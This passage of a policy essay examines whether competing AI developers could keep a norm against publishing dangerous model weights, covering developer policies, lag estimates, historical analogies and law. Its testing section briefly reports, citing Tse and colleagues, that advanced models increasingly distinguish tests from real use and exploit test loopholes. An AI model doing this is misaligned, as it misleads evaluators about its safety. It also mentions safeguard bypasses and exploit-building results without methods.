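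These are inferences from rules that OpenAI and others wrote mainly for closed models. A developer could avoid the rules by giving a model a lower risk rating or by rewriting the policy.

#### Meta's framework

Meta's policy mentions publication directly. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, treats an "open release" as one of five kinds of deployment, alongside internal, limited and controlled deployment and closed release. Meta plans to share weights when doing so is consistent with the framework. The process has several steps:

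1. Meta tests the model before adding safeguards and gives it a risk rating, such as moderate, high or critical.
2. It adds safeguards suited to the kind of release it has planned, then assesses the risk that remains.
3. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves the release, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards.
4. If Meta later publishes a model that it first released as closed, it updates its public report on the model's risks.

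The second version also changed the standard for a dangerous model. In the first, as METR quotes it, Meta asked how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. That was close to the marginal-risk standard Zuckerberg had defended in 2024. Meta now asks whether the model would "substantially contribute" to such an attack. Suppose two models can each guide a novice through the same dangerous laboratory procedure, and one is already public. Publishing the other would not uniquely enable an attack, because the attacker could use the public model, but it might still contribute substantially. The new wording could therefore stop a release that the old wording would have allowed, depending on what Meta counts as substantial.

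*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary on the first version of Meta's framework, interpreted it as mostly saying that Meta would not release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities but might still offer the model through an API. It also considered Meta's threshold for cyberattacks very high. A high threshold makes a conditional policy much less restrictive than it sounds, because few models reach it.

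In August Zuckerberg announced that Meta's board would have the authority to decide whether new models met safety criteria the board had approved. He did not think that he or anyone else should make such decisions alone. The arrangement offers some protection against a chief executive rushing a release, though the board also has a duty to Meta's shareholders. Zuckerberg called on other companies to adopt similar arrangements and wanted some version of the process for the whole industry.

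### How many developers follow a norm

Six of the fourteen developers withhold the weights of their leading model: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Alibaba and ByteDance. Mistral, Nvidia, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi publish theirs. For Meta, Moonshot and Tencent, the status of the newest model is undecided or unconfirmed.

None of the fourteen developers clearly follows a shared norm against publishing weights. The six that withhold their weights could all have commercial reasons for doing so. Anthropic makes the strongest safety argument and may well believe it, but its income also depends on withholding them. Z.ai, Tencent and Moonshot took precautions with particular models without committing to do so again.

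Only Meta and DeepSeek have written policies that explicitly make publishing weights depend on risk. Neither is known to have withheld a model's weights because of its policy, and DeepSeek's was only weeks old at the end of the year. Zuckerberg came closest to proposing a norm when he appealed to other companies, but his appeal was about who should approve any new model, and he did not ask anyone to withhold weights.

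Both written policies come from developers that publish weights and so have to decide when to stop. A company that already withholds the weights of all its best models can go without such a policy. Its competitors then cannot tell whether it would publish a harmless model, or withhold a dangerous one that it could not sell.

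## Whether a norm can hold among competing developers

A single developer can defeat a norm against publishing weights. If thirteen of the fourteen developers compared in the last section withheld a dangerous model and the fourteenth published an equivalent, anyone could download it. Whether the norm holds therefore depends on how many developers can build such a model, as well as how careful each one is.

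Suppose that *n* developers can build it, that each withholds it with probability *q*, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them withhold it is *q*^*n*:

| Developers (*n*) | All withhold if *q* = 0.9 | All withhold if *q* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |

Developers must also decide again with each new generation of models whether to withhold the weights. If each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of withholding them each time, the chance that all five do so is 59% for one generation and 21% for three in a row.

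Developers don't decide independently, which can help the norm or hurt it. They read the same safety research and worry about the same incidents, so they may become cautious together. Suppose an alarming event has an even chance of occurring and would make all ten developers certain to withhold their weights. If it doesn't occur, each independently withholds with probability 0.8. Each developer still withholds 90% of the time on average, but the chance that all ten withhold rises from 35% to about 55%.

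Other developers' restraint can also make publishing more attractive. If nine developers withhold their weights, the tenth gets all the users that a free model attracts. In the extreme case, the ten take turns and exactly one publishes each time, so the norm always fails even though each developer withholds 90% of the time.

### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions would not solve this problem. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who can each take an action that affects everyone. All want what is best for everyone, but each judges the action's value with some error. Whoever overestimates it most is most likely to act, and the more people there are, the larger the biggest overestimate tends to be. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's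 value.

To apply their model to weights, let *V* be the true net benefit of publishing a model, which is negative if publication does more harm than good. Each developer's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and the developer publishes if the estimate is above zero. *F*(*x*) is the chance that the error is below *x*. If *V* is negative:

- One developer mistakenly publishes with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*).
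- At least one of *N* developers does so with probability *P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

If *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a lone developer publishes about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer publishes rises to about 50% with four developers and about 82% with ten, even though none of them is greedy or reckless.

A developer can correct for the curse by recognising that if it were the only one in favour of publishing, its estimate would probably be too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious it should be when good and bad actions are equally common and the errors are as described above. With two developers, each should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

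They doubt that people can do such calculations in practice, so they also suggest simpler rules, such as a majority vote among those able to act. But a participant might vote while planning to go ahead whatever the result, and people who are affected by the decision but unable to act themselves might have no vote. Obeying national laws doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the country that judges publication most favourably would decide for everyone.

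Requiring every developer to approve a release would risk the opposite error, because the most cautious one could keep a harmless model from the public. A good norm would therefore follow something like the developers' median judgement.

The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them would presumably have objected. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse would have partly corrected that bias.

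Whether it would do so for AI depends on whether developers tend to publish or withhold. The researchers around Connor Leahy in 2019 expected everyone to publish, so the curse would have made that bias worse. Companies that sell access tend to withhold, and a developer who publishes when they don't may be correcting a mistake.

### Who gains by publishing

Companies also have their own interests, which the curse leaves out. Roughly, a developer profits from publishing a model's weights if *G* > *S* + *D*, where:

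- *G* is what it gains in users, customers and recruits.
- *S* is the income it loses because people no longer need to buy access from it.
- *D* is what other people's disapproval costs it, including any legal penalty.

OpenAI and Anthropic earn so much from selling access to their best models that they would withhold the weights even if *D* were zero. A follower with few sales would lose little revenue by publishing its weights, so a norm can restrain it only by making *D* large.

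Thinking Machines, an American start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, trails the leading developers and has an obvious reason to publish weights. In July 2026 it released those of its first model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was focusing on customisation rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on tests. It also runs Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models. Free weights advertise such a service and lose the company few sales.

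When followers publish weights, they also reduce the leaders' income. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue. Leaders therefore have a commercial reason to want a norm that would bind their followers, which gives followers a reason to distrust any norm that leaders propose.

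Chip sellers profit whether or not developers publish their weights. Closed developers buy chips to train and run their models, and anyone who runs a downloaded model needs chips too. Thinking Machines trained Inkling on Nvidia's latest hardware. So many developers depend on Nvidia's chips that its disapproval could hurt one badly, but Nvidia has no commercial reason to disapprove of publication.

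A developer's position can also change, so a norm that suits it one year may not suit it the next. Meta withheld its best model shortly before it began selling access, then published the weights of a strong one when it was trailing its competitors.

### When restraint cost something

The best test of a norm is whether a developer that would gain by publishing withholds anyway. Among the companies, Z.ai came closest to doing so when it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026. It first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights last.

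Z.ai also explained why it would eventually publish the weights. According to Axios, the company said GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, including some in the core of the Linux operating system. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, but acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were public. It considered the model risky enough to delay the release, but planned to wait only two weeks.

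*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary delay with the permanent precaution at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic can still charge the organisations that register, whereas Z.ai would have had to give up its main way of attracting users. Each day of delay may therefore have hurt Z.ai's business more than a day of required registration hurts theirs.

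Thinking Machines held back a smaller version of Inkling, with 276 billion parameters, until it had finished testing, according to *Inkling* (Willison, 2026). This probably wasn't an example of a norm against publishing weights, because the company had already published the full model, with 975 billion parameters.

Leahy is still the only developer in these cases who gave up publication for good, and his copy of GPT-2 was poor. No company has clearly withheld a strong model indefinitely when it stood to gain by publishing it.

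### How much time withholding buys

If the leaders withhold their weights and the followers publish, withholding only delays wide access. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the delay for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It used an index that combines scores from many tests, and worked in three steps:

1. For each day, find the best open-weight model released so far.
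2. Look back for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.
3. Count the days since that date, then average the results.

Open models lagged by an average of four months. The method behind this figure favors them. Epoch AI recalculated the index from many random samples of the test results and counted an open model as caught up if it won in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

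Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, for example, and it scored 151.6 on the index. GPT-5, from the previous August, had scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November, had scored 153.5. By the stricter rule, K2.6 had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, so it was at least five months behind at release. The gap then grew by a day for every day without a better open model.

Epoch AI thought its estimate of the gap between open and closed models might be too low. Closed developers do not always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise more heavily for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a gap of four months into nearly eight. But people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the Chinese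 models, and poor hosting could make those models look worse than they are.

A lag in months also doesn't measure the gap in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind because GPT-5.4 had scored the same 51 on another index that much earlier. But by the time GLM-5.2 matched that score, Claude Fable 5 had scored 60.

UK AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with up to five attempts at each, and on simulated attacks against networks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and got as far on the networks as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. Open models from most of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. UK AISI gave the network result less weight because it had fewer networks than tasks. It did not tune the open models to get the best out of them. It also warned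 that open models might not match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a newer figure for hacking, based on GLM-5.3.

| Estimate (2026) | Ability | Open model or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (May) | General | January to May | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb (June) | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
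| CAISI (July) | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI (July) | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI (July) | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI (October) | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates come from different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap in hacking ability widened after July. Together they suggest that withholding weights provides a delay of between three and eight months.

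One follower's restraint adds very little to this. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January, and Z.ai released GLM-5 fifteen days later. They scored 148.2 and 146.6 on Epoch AI's index, and the scores were too uncertain to say which model was better. Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points, or four to six months, so the 1.6-point difference between these two models amounts to about a month. If Moonshot had withheld K2.5, the public would have waited about two weeks for something similar. Restraint would delay access much longer if all the leading publishers joined in.

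#### What defenders can do in that time

UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. They have to fix flaws and get the fixes to users. Projects such as the Firefox browser sometimes put a fix in their public code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In an October test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

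Open models can also make failed attacks cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Defenders get the same savings but may not be able to adapt as fast. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that ransomware criminals can change tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

A lag of a few months therefore helps a software company that repairs its products quickly more than it helps a hospital with old equipment. If Amodei is right that defences against an engineered virus would take years, the lag would give little protection from biological attacks.

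### How distillation shortens the lag

A developer that is behind can catch up faster by sending a stronger model many questions and fine-tuning its own model to imitate the replies. This saves some of the work of figuring out how to get good answers. A closed developer can forbid the practice, hide its model's reasoning and ban suspicious accounts, but it still has to answer its customers' questions.

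Open models make distillation even easier. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by several of them, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training. Moonshot could not have cut off anyone running a downloaded copy. Each published model therefore helps more developers build the next one, which raises *n* and makes a norm less likely to hold.

The measured lags combine every way of catching up, so they don't show how many months distillation saves. GLM-5.3's result on a hacking test suggests that other methods matter too. It nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic had restricted that model to selected defenders. Few outsiders could have collected Mythos Preview's answers, so Z.ai probably relied more on training GLM-5.3 through hacking practice, perhaps with help from other models' outputs. Restricting access to a model's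 answers as well as its weights makes copying harder, but competitors can still develop the same abilities themselves.

### The physicists of 1939 and 1940

Physicists tried to keep a similar norm just before the Second World War. By early 1939 they knew that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would build one and asked colleagues in America and France not to publish their measurements.

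Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. In March and April it reported that splitting uranium released neutrons and estimated how many. Joliot-Curie told Szilard's group that the proposal was reasonable but had come too late, because related American work had already reached the press. Szilard's colleagues then published the results they had withheld. Also in April, German scientists alerted their government to the military uses of uranium.

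Bostrom and colleagues describe a less public defection, by the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realised that a chain reaction was possible and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and helped start the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. He abandoned his restraint because of what he believed about a competitor, and AI developers often justify going faster in the same way.

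Restraint worked better in 1940. The American physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review papers on uranium, and journal editors held back the sensitive ones. The journals recorded when they received each paper, so authors could still prove later that they had made a discovery first. There were lapses. In June an American journal published the discovery of neptunium, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested. The American government later took over the research and imposed secrecy by law.

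Unlike in 1939, the scientists had a common enemy, a few editors controlled publication, and nobody had to give up credit for a discovery. Even so, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that American and British papers on nuclear fission had stopped, and he warned Stalin that those countries were probably working on a bomb.

AI developers have few of these advantages. A company can publish weights on its own website without an editor's approval. The leading developers are in countries that compete with each other, and many profit by publishing. Developers also show what their models can do whenever they sell access, so competitors don't have to infer what is possible from silence.

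People who download a model can run it the same day, whereas a government that read about neutrons in 1939 still needed years of work and huge factories to build a bomb. A lapse in restraint is therefore more damaging with model weights, and most of the conditions that made physicists' restraint work in 1940 are missing.

### Limiting the norm to dangerous models

A conditional norm restricts developers less than a complete ban on publishing, because they can still publish models below the danger threshold. But it is harder to enforce, because anyone can see that a company has published weights, while only the company may know whether the model passed the threshold. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta published its most advanced open models in 2025 without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework.

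If a norm relies on thresholds such as the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss, a developer could defect by choosing a higher threshold than its competitors, by rating a model just below the line, or by changing its policy. Independent testers might notice once they had the weights, but by then everyone else would have them too. Zhang says the American and British governments have recognised restricting weights as one of the strongest safeguards, yet have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

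#### The November 2026 framework

Tse and colleagues offered developers a common procedure in November 2026. It matters who wrote it, because the authors came from Concordia AI, the Beijing safety consultancy, and from Z.ai, which publishes its best models. They sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm. The developer can publish the weights.
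- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with extra precautions. The developer releases the model in stages, gives vetted researchers access, or offers an API while it decides about the weights.
- **Red:** The model has crossed a limit for a particular danger, such as helping with a biological attack. The developer suspends the release and assesses the model again.

An open model should move out of the green zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor users after release. Tse and colleagues also want developers to judge a model by the most a well-equipped attacker could get out of it, and to repeat the tests after any important change to its training, tools or how it is released.

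The framework leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. Tse and colleagues want developers to assess a model's abilities, its likely users and society's defences together, without a separate threshold for each, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. Defences also vary between countries, but weights published in a well-prepared country reach unprepared ones the same day.

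Z.ai is the obvious company to watch for violations, since it helped write the framework and would gain by bending its rules. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, although Anthropic later bypassed the published model's safeguards in most of its tests. Concordia, which wrote the framework with Z.ai, could criticise the company, and platforms such as Hugging Face could ask for safety documents before hosting a model. But if Z.ai discovered after publication that a model belonged in the red zone, neither Concordia nor the platforms could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

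#### Thinking Machines' staged path

Thinking Machines released *A Safe Path to Open Weights* on 31 July 2026, about two weeks after it published Inkling. The company proposed to test models thoroughly, release them in stages, support defenders, and study whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence. If they could be separated, developers would give up much less by following a norm, because they could still publish a useful model without its most dangerous abilities. Tse and colleagues describe early experiments in which researchers trained certain abilities into modules that a developer could leave out at release, but this method has worked only at small scale.

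Developers can easily abandon staged release under pressure. If a competitor publishes while a developer is still testing, the developer loses users by waiting and may decide that waiting no longer protects anyone. Outsiders would notice if the developer skipped a stage it had announced, but they could not easily tell whether it took the tests seriously. They can at least complain when a developer discloses too little. Willison found Inkling's safety and technical description much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers, and its account of the training data almost empty. Such criticism does a company little harm unless customers or governments act on it.

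### Testing before release

Government testers could check developers' claims, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be released. But neither body can stop a release, so they could warn the public about a model but could not enforce a threshold.

A developer could defect by releasing the API and the weights together, or by letting testers use a weaker version than the one it later published. The testers could discover a switch by repeating their tests on the published weights, but only after people had downloaded them. Tse and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model might therefore look safer than it is, even if its developer cooperates fully.

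Tests done before publication are still the most useful kind for a norm, because they give critics something definite to object to and make it harder for a developer to claim ignorance later.

### What European law adds

The European Union's AI Act does not forbid publishing weights, and it partly exempts open models from its documentation rules unless they pose "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause large-scale harm. Developers of models that pose this risk must report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and test them, including against deliberate attacks. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that the Code emphasises safeguards and documentation before release because developers can't monitor published models.

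The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's estimates put several leading open models below that threshold, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Kimi K2.5, 4.9 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120b and 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Inkling was probably just above it. The rule of thumb used earlier for China's draft export limits gives 6 × 41 billion active parameters × 45 trillion training tokens, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so their developers cannot be sure of escaping the rules.

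A developer could try to avoid the Act by not offering a model in Europe, though Europeans might still download it from elsewhere. Someone who changes a model enough to alter its risks can become legally responsible for the new version, but an anonymous person who removes the safeguards and posts the result is unlikely to report it.

The Commission's AI Office would be the most likely to notice a breach by a known company, because it can demand documents and examine models. The Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so European law has a much larger *D* than criticism alone. It can also order a company to withdraw a model, but that would do little about weights already in circulation.

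### What competition law allows

Competing companies that agree to withhold their weights risk breaking antitrust law. American and European law both restrict agreements between competitors that reduce what customers can buy, and free models are a major source of competition for the companies that sell access. A developer may decide alone to withhold a model, but if several agree to do so, a court could find that they have formed a cartel, even if they sincerely want to prevent harm.

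A safety purpose does not automatically protect an agreement between competitors from competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that competitors may not defend such a restriction by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An agreement that covered only models shown by testing to pose a specific danger would be easier to justify than a general promise to withhold weights. European law also allows some restrictive agreements if they bring benefits that customers share, go no further than necessary and leave enough competition in place. It is uncertain how a court would apply these rules to model weights.

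Companies could not enforce an unlawful agreement in court, so any of them could leave it without penalty. Competition authorities might notice the agreement, and so might customers who had lost a cheap alternative. The law also limits how companies can punish a developer that publishes its weights. Each company may criticise the developer publicly, but a joint refusal to sell it chips or computing power could be an illegal boycott.

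Developers would be safer following a standard set by an independent body, provided each decided for itself whether to adopt it. Governments could also make the standard compulsory by law, which would bind companies that had refused to adopt it, but only in countries that passed the law.
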